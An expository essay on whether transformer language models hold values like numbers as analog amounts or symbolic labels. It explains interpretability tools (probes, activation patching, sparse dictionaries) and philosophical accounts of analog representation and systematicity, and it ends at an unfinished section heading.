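# Analog and symbolic computation in transformers, and what it means for auditors

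## How a transformer holds information and how auditors inspect it

A transformer is the type of artificial neural network behind most language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of layers, and turns the result back into text. The lists could represent a step of reasoning in symbolic form, as discrete parts whose arrangement determines what the whole means, or in analog form, as quantities that rise and fall with what they stand for.

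A model might need to keep track of the number of chairs in a word problem, say 42. It could hold 42 as a label, with the label for 41 no closer to it than the label for 7. Or it could hold 42 as an amount, with a state that lies between the states for 41 and 43.

An auditor is anyone who checks from outside what a model computed and whether its stated reasoning is the reasoning it used. Auditors need to know whether the model holds a value as an amount or as a label, because the two fail differently and require different tools to read. A small disturbance to an amount produces a nearby amount, so 42 may drift to 43, and any reading of the state needs a margin of error. A label can keep its meaning through small disturbances, but when it does fail, the value that replaces 42 may be far from it. A tool that measures amounts on a scale doesn't work on labels that have no order.

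Auditors often start from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Words are discrete, so a model prints the same "42" whether its internal state was a sharp label or an amount somewhere around 42. The internal states also hold more information than the text shows. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers recovered information from models' internal vectors that the next-word predictions did not contain, including the correct answer in cases where the model had made up an answer.

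### From one token to the next

A language model operates on tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that stand for whole words or pieces of words. Depending on the vocabulary, "42" may be one token or two. For each token, the model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called its embedding. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this vector starts out generic, and the layers then refine it using the surrounding text.

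From there on the model keeps one running vector at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Each layer has an attention part and a part called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out a step that rescales it:

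$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer have added so far. The residual stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within the attention part) often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore keep information in different subspaces (separate sets of directions), where it stays unless a later layer removes it.

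Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the available positions by taking dot products (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In "The hall had 42 chairs and Anna removed 5, which left", a head at "left" could put most of its weight on the position of "42" and copy information about that number to the position of "left".

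The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the vector into a much larger set of values, called neurons, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. If attention has brought information about 42 and about 5 to the same position, an MLP there could combine the two into information about 37.

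After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities, outputs a token, and takes the extended text as its next input. In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write down intermediate results and compute further with them. Information also reaches later positions through attention heads, which read the internal vectors at earlier positions. These vectors may hold information that the written text doesn't express.

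### Features and dictionaries

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, while its weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a direction or small region in the activations that corresponds to something identifiable in the input or the task. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the related behaviour.

Features often don't have a neuron to themselves, and one neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The individual axes of the residual stream also have no special meaning. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. An auditor therefore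 has to search for the meaningful directions.

A sparse feature dictionary is a product of that search. It is a long list of directions, learned from a large sample of activations, in which a few entries at a time suffice to rebuild any given vector: $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ gives their strengths, nearly all of them zero. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to minimise

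$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation. The second grows with the total strength of the entries in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers or other models then name each entry based on the texts that activate it.

An entry has both a direction and a strength, so a dictionary could in principle show 42 as either a label or an amount. An entry that switches on only for 42 would look like a label, while one whose strength grows with the number in the text would look like an amount. But the method describes everything as a sum of a few straight directions, even if the model works differently. Barez and colleagues regard that assumption as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

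### Probes and patches

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity or label from activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), for instance, trains a probe to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an open language model. It runs the model on 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and takes the residual-stream vector $h$, which has 4,096 entries, at layer 8 and the last token of the name. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant $b$: $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to bring the predicted years as close as possible to the true ones.

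*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats probing as a simple test for information, because a probe's error on new examples would stay high if the activations carried no information about the target. High error is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since the activations may carry it in a form the probe cannot read.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks (of an older kind than transformers) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the networks' sentence vectors about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of that information seems to have come from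 the word vectors the networks started with.

An auditor has to interfere with a model to find out what information it uses. Activation patching replaces some of the model's activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. An auditor runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

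Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probing and patching on a transformer that counts shapes in an image. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and an extra position, the CLS token, that collects evidence for the final answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet swapping in the vectors from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged, apparently because attention no longer carried anything from those patches to the CLS token. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their vectors flipped the answer. Language models also show a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, removing features that both a true/false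 probe and the model's answer depended on flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe.

Swapping a whole component is crude when that component carries many features at once. An auditor can instead swap the activation along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations in runs A and B extend along it, the patched activation is

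$$\mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was. That leaves the problem of finding $v$.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the directions. Their toy example is a network with two neurons that computes "P and Q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of P and Q. The output is the sum of the neurons minus 1.8, and any value above zero counts as true. To test whether the first neuron stands for P, we can run the network with P false and Q true, but replace that neuron's value with its value from a run where both are true. If the neuron stood for P, the output would become true, but it is about −0.26, which counts as false. If we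 instead rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees and swap the first coordinate, the output rises to about 0.08, which counts as true, so the network does hold P as a separate variable, but in a combination of the two neurons.

In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so the auditor has to train it. The auditor first writes a hypothesis as a small program with named variables. Then, keeping the model's weights fixed, the auditor trains the rotation so that swapping a subspace changes the model's output in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the program's output. Interchange intervention accuracy measures the result as the share of new swaps on which the model's answer matches the program's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with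 a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues show that a search for directions that change the output can also find ones the model never relied on. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. The first number differs between the runs but has no effect downstream, while the second can change the output but is zero in both runs. Patching from A into B along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The diagonal then appears to be where the model stores the feature, although the model doesn't normally use this route. Makelov and colleagues expect this problem especially inside MLP layers and consider patches on the residual stream less prone to it.

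### Vehicle, content and format

An auditor who finds a direction that tracks 42 and confirms that the answer depends on it still can't tell whether the model represents 42 as a label or an amount. Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, content and format. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, in this case a pattern of activations. The content is what it represents, the number 42. The format is how the vehicle is organised to convey the content. The numeral "42" and a row of 42 pebbles have the same content in different formats, so adding one to the row takes another pebble, while adding one to the numeral takes a rule about digits.

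An internal state that represents something can also misrepresent it, and auditors can test for this. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the internal state, and changing the state to "singular" produces the right verb, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. An auditor could test a wrong answer about the chairs in the same way.

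Format is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what determines it. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) defines it by what a system can do with its vehicles, including which values they can take and how changing one constrains the others. The paper compares this to action figures, some with limbs that stop at any angle and others with limbs that jerk between fixed positions. Other philosophers define format by the kind of content, or by the mapping from vehicle to content. The paper's computational account suits an auditor best because it defines format by properties that an experiment can vary. On this account, if 42 is an amount, a small push in the right direction gives 43, and a similar push takes 7 to 8. If 42 is a label, the step to 43 requires a stored connection between the two.

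Running on digital chips doesn't show that a transformer computes with symbols. Every number in the residual stream is a string of bits, but the chip's vehicles are not the model's. Even the bits rest on voltages that vary continuously, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out, and they count as bits because the circuits downstream respond only to which of two ranges a voltage falls in. One level up, the layers of a transformer multiply and add the numbers that the bits encode, and a number that changes in very fine steps can serve as an amount.

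Arguing from the mathematics of vectors fails for a similar reason. Vectors can vary smoothly, but the operations applied to them may discard most of that variation, just as circuits do with voltages. In the two-neuron network, every output above zero means "true", whether it is 0.08 or 8. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, and when softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position, the scores behind it can change considerably with almost no effect. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* distinguishes medium from format. The medium depends on how many ways a state can vary, and the format depends on which of those variations affect the model's operations.

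Mallory also argues against looking for a single format in the whole model. Some ways of assigning tokens are pure labelling, where the system of labels has no meaningful relation to the things they stand for, while other parts of the same network have a structure that mirrors structure in the world. A transformer could then take in 42 as a label and represent it as an amount a few layers later, so an auditor who had identified the format at one layer would have to test again at the next.

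## What makes a representation analog

To find out whether a layer represents 42 as an amount, an auditor needs a definition of analog representation. Philosophers have argued about the definition since the 1960s, mostly using clocks, thermometers and early computers as examples. Some define analog representation as representation that varies continuously, while others define it as the representation of one quantity by another that rises and falls with it. The second definition leaves open whether transformers qualify, but the first would rule them out, at least on ordinary chips, because a chip stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, which can encode only finitely many values.

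### Continuity

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) gave the classic continuity account of analog representation, and Lewis's *Analog and Digital* (1971) restates it for numbers. A scheme represents numbers with marks, such as pointer positions, pulses or written numerals. It is analog if it is dense, meaning that between any two different marks there could be a third, standing for a number in between. The positions of a pointer sweeping over a dial are dense in this sense. A scheme is digital if it is differentiated, meaning that one could in principle determine exactly which number each mark represents, as with a row of numerals.

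Engineers often use "analog" to mean continuous and "digital" to mean discrete, and several philosophers have defended versions of this view. According to *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley 2020), Papayannopoulos (2020) counts two connected wheels as analog if they turn smoothly, but as digital if gear teeth make them move in steps. By the same standard, a clock whose second hand ticks instead of sweeping is not analog.

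Lewis's counterexample is a computer that takes in numbers as settings of a resistor, with 137 ohms standing for 137. In one design, a contact slides along a wire. In another, a switch puts a whole number of one-ohm resistors into the circuit. Lewis argues that the computer is analog in both cases, although only the sliding contact gives a dense scheme.

The second device multiplies by draining containers. To multiply 3 by 17, we put 3 grams of material in container X and 17 grams in container Y. X drains at one gram per second, while a large reservoir drains into container Z at a rate set by the amount in Y, 17 grams per second. X empties after three seconds. We then close the reservoir and find 51 grams in Z. The procedure is the same with a liquid or with one-gram metal pellets, so Lewis saw no reason to call it analog with the liquid and digital with the pellets.

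Maley adds that some twentieth-century analog computers had parts whose output jumped between values. In a step-function generator, a rotating contact touched a series of wires attached at different points along a resistor. The output might jump from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1, where 7.5 volts represented the number 7.5. Engineers sometimes chose such parts over smooth approximations because they were more accurate. A smooth approximation to a step still slopes slightly after the jump, and a component that adds up its input over time turns that slope into a growing error.

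If analog representations must be continuous, then these parts were digital. John Haugeland called a device much like Lewis's digital in 1981, comparing it to a stack of silver dollars that a croupier counts by height. But "digital" then covers two different ways of representing seven. The step-function generator represents it as seven volts, which can go straight into the smooth parts of an analog computer. A digital computer represents it as 0111, with a separate voltage for each digit, and engineers who joined the two kinds of machine had to build converters between them. For an auditor too, it is more useful to know whether a state represents a number as an amount or as a numeral than whether it is smooth or stepped, because this determines which operations will work on the state.

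### Magnitudes represented by magnitudes

Lewis's pellets are analog because more pellets stand for a larger number. Maley adopts Christopher Peacocke's (2019) statement of the general idea: "Analog representation is representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes." A magnitude is anything that comes in greater and lesser amounts, such as length, voltage or temperature.

Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), turns this into three conditions. Something that represents a quantity $Q$ does so in analog form, with resolution $r$, if:

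1. It has a property $P$ whose amount specifies the amount of $Q$.
2. The amount of $P$ is a monotonic function of the amount of $Q$, and this function preserves the order of the amounts.
3. A rise or fall in $P$ reflects a rise or fall in $Q$, but a change in $Q$ shows up in $P$ only if it is larger than $r$.

"Monotonic" means that the function may stay level but never reverses direction. Maley's 2020 version also allows functions that decrease throughout, as in a thermometer whose column gets shorter as the air gets warmer.

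Maley's own example is a thermometer that covers 0 to 100 °C with a column of 0 to 100 cm and moves only in whole centimetres, so its resolution is one degree. Suppose that it rounds down. The property $P$ is the height of the column, and the function is

$$f(T) = \lfloor T \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean "the largest whole number not above $T$". At 20.2 °C the column stands at 20 cm, at 20.7 °C it still stands at 20 cm, and at 21.1 °C it stands at 21 cm. A warmer temperature never gives a shorter column, so the second condition holds. If the column has risen, the temperature has risen, but if the column has stayed put, the temperature may still have changed by a fraction of a degree.

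The example also shows that the third condition is a little too strict as worded. The column moves when the temperature goes from 20.9 to 21.1 °C, a change of only 0.2 degrees. The resolution guarantees that a change of a full degree always moves the column, but a smaller change may or may not move it.

In the 2020 version, the resolution $r$ also allows for noise. A second hand may tremble slightly after each tick, but differences smaller than $r$ don't count as differences in the time it shows. Auditors need this allowance because the activation for 42 is unlikely to be exactly the same in every sentence.

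A digital thermometer's display is not analog. As Maley writes in *Structural and Analog Representation*, a height of 74 cm is taller than one of 73 cm, while the digits "74" are only a different sequence from "73". The voltages inside a digital computer don't simply rise with the number they represent either. Nine is 1001 in binary and ten is 1010, so going from nine to ten raises one voltage, lowers another and leaves two unchanged.

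A representation that fails the conditions isn't necessarily digital. For Maley, a digital representation of a number consists of digits whose positions give them their values, such as ones, twos and fours. A code that assigned signal flags to temperatures at random would be neither analog nor digital. Lewis's example is a number defined by a convoluted formula over 36 voltages, which fits neither of his definitions and, he admits, has no use. A representation can also combine the two kinds. A binary numeral is digital as a whole, but each digit alone is a crude analog representation, since five volts stand for 1 and zero volts for 0.

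### Which correspondence counts

Maley's second condition requires a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. For an order, this means if $a \le b$, then $f(a) \le f(b)$. An isomorphism also preserves relations, but it has to pair the elements of the two sets one to one. Many philosophers have used isomorphism to explain analog representation. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) also does this, and measures how close a system comes to isomorphism. A map that uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities but swaps the two darkest gets a score of 99/100.

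A ticking second hand is a problem for isomorphism. It has 60 positions, but a minute contains far more than 60 moments, so the two cannot be paired one-to-one. Maley's *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* considers pairing each position with a set of moments instead, but the size of those sets depends on the clock, not on time. For example, a stopwatch that shows seconds and one that shows milliseconds measure the same thing at different resolutions.

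Mallory earlier defined analog structure by a partial isomorphism, which may leave some elements out but still pairs the rest one to one. Mallory dropped this definition in a 2026 exchange with Maley. Two states can't have the same content if the pairing is one to one, and Mallory now sees no reason to rule out that redundancy.

Maley and Mallory agree on homomorphism, but Maley wants to let one state represent many nearby values, while Mallory wants to let many states represent one value. A transformer may need both, because the vector for 42 could vary from sentence to sentence, and one small region of activation space could cover both 42 and 43. Maley's function maps each quantity to only one state, so an auditor would have to group the vectors that the model treats alike before applying it.

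Homomorphisms are also easy to find. Suppose that a column of 12 cm stands for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C. If we define an order on heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the mapping preserves order. Similarly, an auditor with one hundred activation vectors and one hundred numbers can always order the vectors to match the numbers. If preserving some relation were enough, every representation with a different state for each number would be analog.

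Maley replies that the relation has to be the natural order of the magnitudes, from less to more. This answers the objection for heights and temperatures, but Lee and colleagues think that even the natural order isn't enough, because it also matters which relations the rule of interpretation uses. They imagine someone who assigns temperatures to heights at random and happens to produce the usual scale. The resulting thermometer gives the same readings as an ordinary one, but they don't consider it analog, because its rule is a list of separate entries rather than "taller means warmer".

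The closest thing to a rule for interpreting a language model's activations is what the later layers do with them, since nobody wrote one. Two models might give the same outputs for every number from 0 to 99, even though one stores a separate response to each activation and the other responds to the activation's size. To tell the models apart, an auditor would have to test activations between or beyond the ones these numbers produce.

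### Does anything have to use the structure?

Maley and Mallory still disagree about the role of such operations. Mallory holds that a set of states has analog structure if relations among the states mirror relations among their contents, but that the model uses those relations to represent only when some operation acts on them. Mallory calls this use structural representation, while Maley holds that structural and analog representation are the same thing.

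Suppose the activations for 41, 42 and 43 lie in order along a line, but every later layer only checks which of a hundred stored vectors the activation matches. The model then uses the three states as labels, even though they are ordered. Mallory grants that the order could still be useful, because a slightly wrong state would represent only a slightly wrong number.

Maley objects to building operations into the definition. A photograph is analog although it isn't a mechanism. A simple anemometer, which measures wind speed by how fast its head turns, does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight, an analog computer for aiming bombs, took in wind speed as the angle of a dial and passed it through several thousand moving parts. Maley counts both the head's speed and the dial's angle as analog representations of wind speed, however simple or complicated the later steps are.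 Because the states preserve the order of the quantities they represent, a mechanism that could detect which of two states is greater could also determine which of two quantities is greater. For Maley, the quality of the representation doesn't depend on how much a system exploits that order.

The disagreement has less effect inside a neural network than one might expect. Maley admits that matching an order isn't enough to make something a representation. For example, a statue in his office warms and cools with the air around it but doesn't represent the air's temperature. We can point to the people who built and read a thermometer, but an activation has no such readers. For language models, Maley recommends checking what changes a candidate state and what that state affects downstream.

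His account of analog computation also requires the mechanism to respond to the property that does the representing, so a fan that cools a circuit doesn't compute with the circuit's voltages. Verifying reasoning means verifying computation, so an auditor has to show that the model uses the order, whichever philosopher is right about the word "representation". A successful probe isn't enough to show this. In the last layers of Huang and Chang's shape counter, a probe could read a count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

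Token codes are pure labels, so a tokenizer might give "42" the number 5,000 and "43" the number 900. Mallory also finds content in directions in a transformer's embedding space and in the distances between activations, which attention makes available to the rest of the model. Older recurrent networks compress the text read so far into a single vector, and Mallory sees no operation in them that compares one word's embedding with another's.

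Strictly speaking, attention computes dot products, not distances. The two are connected by

$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

so if all queries $q$ and keys $k$ have fixed lengths, a larger dot product means a smaller distance.

Whether an attention head exploits the order of its keys can depend on a single setting, the factor that multiplies its scores before the softmax. As a made-up example, suppose the keys for the numbers 42 to 51 are vectors of length one, fanned out at intervals of 10 degrees, and the query points the same way as the key for 42. The dot products are 1 for 42, about 0.985 for 43 and 0 for 51. If the factor is 10, 43 gets about 86 percent as much weight as 42, and 51 gets almost none, so nearby numbers have similar effects. If the factor is 1,000, with the same keys, even 43 gets practically no weight, so the head finds only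 exact matches and makes no use of the keys' order.

### Four test cases

A **one-hot vector** has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. With 101 entries, it can represent any whole number from 0 to 100, so 42 has its 1 in the 43rd entry. Every such vector has length 1, and any two are the same distance apart, so neither length nor distance reflects the size of the number. The position of the 1 increases with the number only because we chose to list the entries in that order. If we shuffled the entries, along with the weights applied to them, the network would behave exactly as before.

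One might still call each entry a very coarse amount, since it can be 0 or 1. Maley discusses this idea using two sensors at a supermarket checkout. One measures the distance to the groceries and switches on a light when they are close enough. We could refine it by making the light brighten as they approach, so even with two settings it is an analog representation of very low resolution. The other switches on the light when something breaks a beam. Maley sees nothing to refine here, because an object can't be more or less present. An entry for "exactly 42" resembles the beam sensor, while an entry for "more than 42" could be a coarse amount.

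So a one-hot vector isn't analog. Nor is it digital in Maley's sense, since its places don't work like ones and tens.

**The length of an activation along a direction** is the best candidate for an amount. If the length is 4.1 for 41 chairs, 4.2 for 42 and 4.3 for 43, the lengths keep the order of the numbers, which Maley requires. If the surrounding text can shift the length for 42 anywhere between 4.1 and 4.3, the resolution is coarser than one chair.

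However, the value has to keep rising as the number of chairs rises. Some neurons in the brain fire fastest when an edge is at one particular angle and more slowly at angles on either side. A direction that peaked at 42 chairs in this way would give the same value for 41 and 43, so it could represent closeness to 42 but not the number of chairs.

An auditor also has to distinguish a vector's length along a direction from its overall length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares equal-sized changes to overall length and to direction in Pythia models. Attention accounted for only about 30 percent of the effect of changing direction, and the step that rescales the vector for a similar share of the effect of changing length. Adding to an activation along one direction usually changes both its direction and its overall length, so an auditor can't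 assume that the effect comes only from the intended change in length along that direction.

**A position on a circle** is harder to classify. Maley counts the angle of a second hand as analog, and within one minute it meets his conditions. But after 59 seconds the hand returns to the top, so a later time has a smaller angle. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with hue. A photograph that represents hues with hues is surely analog, even though red isn't more or less than green in hue. They conclude that analog representation doesn't need magnitudes, only relations that the rule of interpretation preserves. A circle preserves nearness and order around the loop, so it can meet their condition while failing Maley's at the point where the angle returns to zero.

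If the circle has a period of 10, 42 and 52 share a position, so the angle can give only the last digit. To identify the whole number, the model needs other information, perhaps from circles with other periods. Lewis's example of an odometer is a useful comparison for the circular codes that researchers have found for numbers in language models. Each wheel turns through an angle, but the mileage depends on the combination of wheels, each of which counts only in steps, so Lewis calls the odometer digital. A set of circles would resemble it only if the model also rounded each angle to one of a few positions.

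**An output probability** is a magnitude that could be an analog representation of how likely a token is to come next, provided that it rises and falls with that likelihood. It doesn't represent the number in the token. If a model gives "42" a probability of 0.7 and "43" a probability of 0.2, those probabilities don't indicate which number is larger. The model's last step can use the magnitudes by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If it always takes the top token instead, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect.

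A single state can also be analog for one content and symbolic for another. Lee and colleagues describe a thermometer whose column represents temperature by its height, which is analog, and cloud cover by its colour, which is symbolic (blue for clear skies, red for overcast). A residual-stream vector could likewise use one direction to represent how many things there are and an arbitrary code to represent whether they are chairs.

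### Magnitudes made of bits

All four cases depend on the assumption that an activation can be a magnitude. Maley's account gives a strong reason to doubt this. His 2020 definition requires a physical quantity that represents by its amount. In a thermometer, for example, the column is taller at 43 °C than at 42 °C. When an activation in a computer goes from 4.2 to 4.3, no physical quantity in the chip has to increase with it. Some bits change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, just as they do when a binary number goes from nine to ten. On this view, a transformer contains no analog representations, only numerals that the chip computes with digit by digit.

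One might answer that the value of a numeral is physical too, since the voltages determine it. Lewis saw this reply coming. He imagines a computer with 36 voltages and writes down the number they encode:

$$V = \sum_{j=0}^{35} 2^j b_j$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if voltage $j$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The language of physics includes arithmetic, so $V$ is a physical magnitude. But Lewis argues that it is the wrong kind. Analog representation needs magnitudes that a good formulation of physics would take as basic, or could define from basic ones with very little arithmetic, such as a resistance rounded to the nearest ohm. $V$ is his model case of digital representation. The length of an activation along a direction is further still from being basic, because it takes thousands of such numerals, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

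Under the physical requirement, a model would gain analog representations if engineers moved it from a digital chip to one that carried each activation as a voltage, even though its weights and, apart from noise, its answers would stay the same. This may seem odd, but defenders of the requirement can accept it. A digital computer can simulate almost anything, including an analog computer, and a simulation doesn't have to share the physical properties of what it simulates. The physical requirement is the right one for someone who wants to know what kind of machine is in the data centre.

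An auditor usually wants to know instead how a change in one activation affects the next steps of the computation. For that purpose, the encoded values behave much like the thermometer with one-degree steps. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, leaves gaps of 1/32 between the values it can store from 4 to 8, so it stores both 4.19 and 4.20 as 4.1875. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the gap acts as a resolution. The chip's circuits for adding and comparing numbers depend on this order, so the auditor isn't inventing it. The states meet all of Maley's conditions except the requirement that the quantity be physical.

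Without that demand, the definition is too broad. The tokenizer's numbers for "42" and "43" are also stored numerals with an order, and if a tokenizer happened to number all its number words from smallest to largest, those numbers would meet the relaxed conditions. But the model only uses a token's number to look up its embedding, and it would work just as well if the tokens were renumbered and the rows of the embedding table rearranged to match. To exclude this case, we need something like Mallory's requirement that an operation use the order. Maley could omit this requirement for thermometers, which have a physical magnitude, but we need it for simulated magnitudes.

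If simulated magnitudes don't count as analog, an auditor can't assume they behave like physical analog quantities. A single faulty bit can do far more damage than a small fault in a voltage. For example, flipping the first bit of binary 1010 changes ten to two. The auditor also can't conclude from an ordered activation that the hardware adds by combining two voltages, as an analog computer does, or that it would save the same time or energy.

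Whichever label philosophers give the representation, an auditor can expect that shifting it slightly along the right direction will turn 42 into 43, provided that later layers respond to the size of the shift. Rounding, interference from other features and deliberate edits all disturb the encoded values, and how much this changes the answer depends on the model's operations.

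## The systematicity argument and what counts as a symbol

A symbolic system combines labels into structures, and its next step depends on how the labels are arranged. For example, to work out how many of 42 chairs remain after Anna removes 5, it would build a structure such as "Anna removed 5 chairs". A model can have a separate label for each number without combining them this way, so the labels alone don't show that it computes with symbols.

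The usual definition of a symbol system comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 attack on the project of explaining the mind with neural networks, known as connectionism. In it, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and that only a system of symbols explains why. Researchers still cite the argument when they claim that a network does or doesn't reason with symbols.

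### Parts and operations

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if it meets two conditions:

1. Its complex representations contain their constituents. Some representations are atomic. Others have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement.
2. Its operations respond to this structure. A rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P will turn "A and B" into "A", and it will just as readily turn "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "A or B or C".

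They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" on its tape literally contains the expression "A". The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The node has no parts, even though its label does. Renaming the node wouldn't change how the network behaves, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the first machine does.

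Spreading the node over many units wouldn't give it constituents either. A pattern of a thousand activations has a thousand parts, but they are constituents only if they represent something themselves. Even if they do, the network may not be systematic. Suppose it represents "John loves the girl" with three features: John-as-lover, loving, and the-girl-as-loved. Nothing connects John-as-lover to John-as-loved, so the network could lack John-as-loved and be unable to represent "the girl loves John". An auditor who finds a direction for "John is the subject" hasn't yet found a symbol for John that the model can reuse in other roles.

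Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, the relation between a symbol and the expression that contains it must correspond to a physical relation in the brain, and that physical relation must help cause behaviour. As with magnitudes, an auditor can apply this requirement to the activations instead of the chip, and ask whether later layers respond to the parts of a representation.

The definition allows a classical machine to have its whole program wired in rather than stored as rules, as long as the data it works on have explicit structure. So an auditor who searches a model for a stored rule such as "subtract what was removed" and finds none has not ruled out symbols.

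### From abilities to structure

The argument from systematicity runs roughly as follows:

1. People's abilities to think come in related groups. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A classical system explains it, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same operations apply to them.
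4. A network doesn't explain it, because a network may have a node for one thought and none for the other.
5. So the mind is a classical system, and neural networks can at most describe how the brain implements it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing learning a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, where they might know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, and doubt that any animal could learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but not the one in which the triangle is larger.

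Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar argument from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. A finite brain can't store them all, so it must build them from parts. But nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences, and the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that people have such an ability even in principle. They pointed out that people struggle to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, since people easily follow descriptions such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also put clauses inside clauses.

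The two kinds of machine also differ in how they gain memory. A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can use a longer tape without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes the network. A transformer that writes out its reasoning is closer to the Turing machine in this respect, because the text adds memory without changing the weights, at least until the text exceeds the length the transformer can read.

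The version of the argument about inference matters most for checking reasoning. People who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a sentence listing four people can also infer it from a sentence listing three. A network with a separate node for each premise could handle lists of one, three and five people but fail on lists of two, four and six. Inference also requires words to keep their meaning. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply "turtles are slower than Ferraris" only if "slower" means the same thing in all three sentences.

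### A language with four sentences

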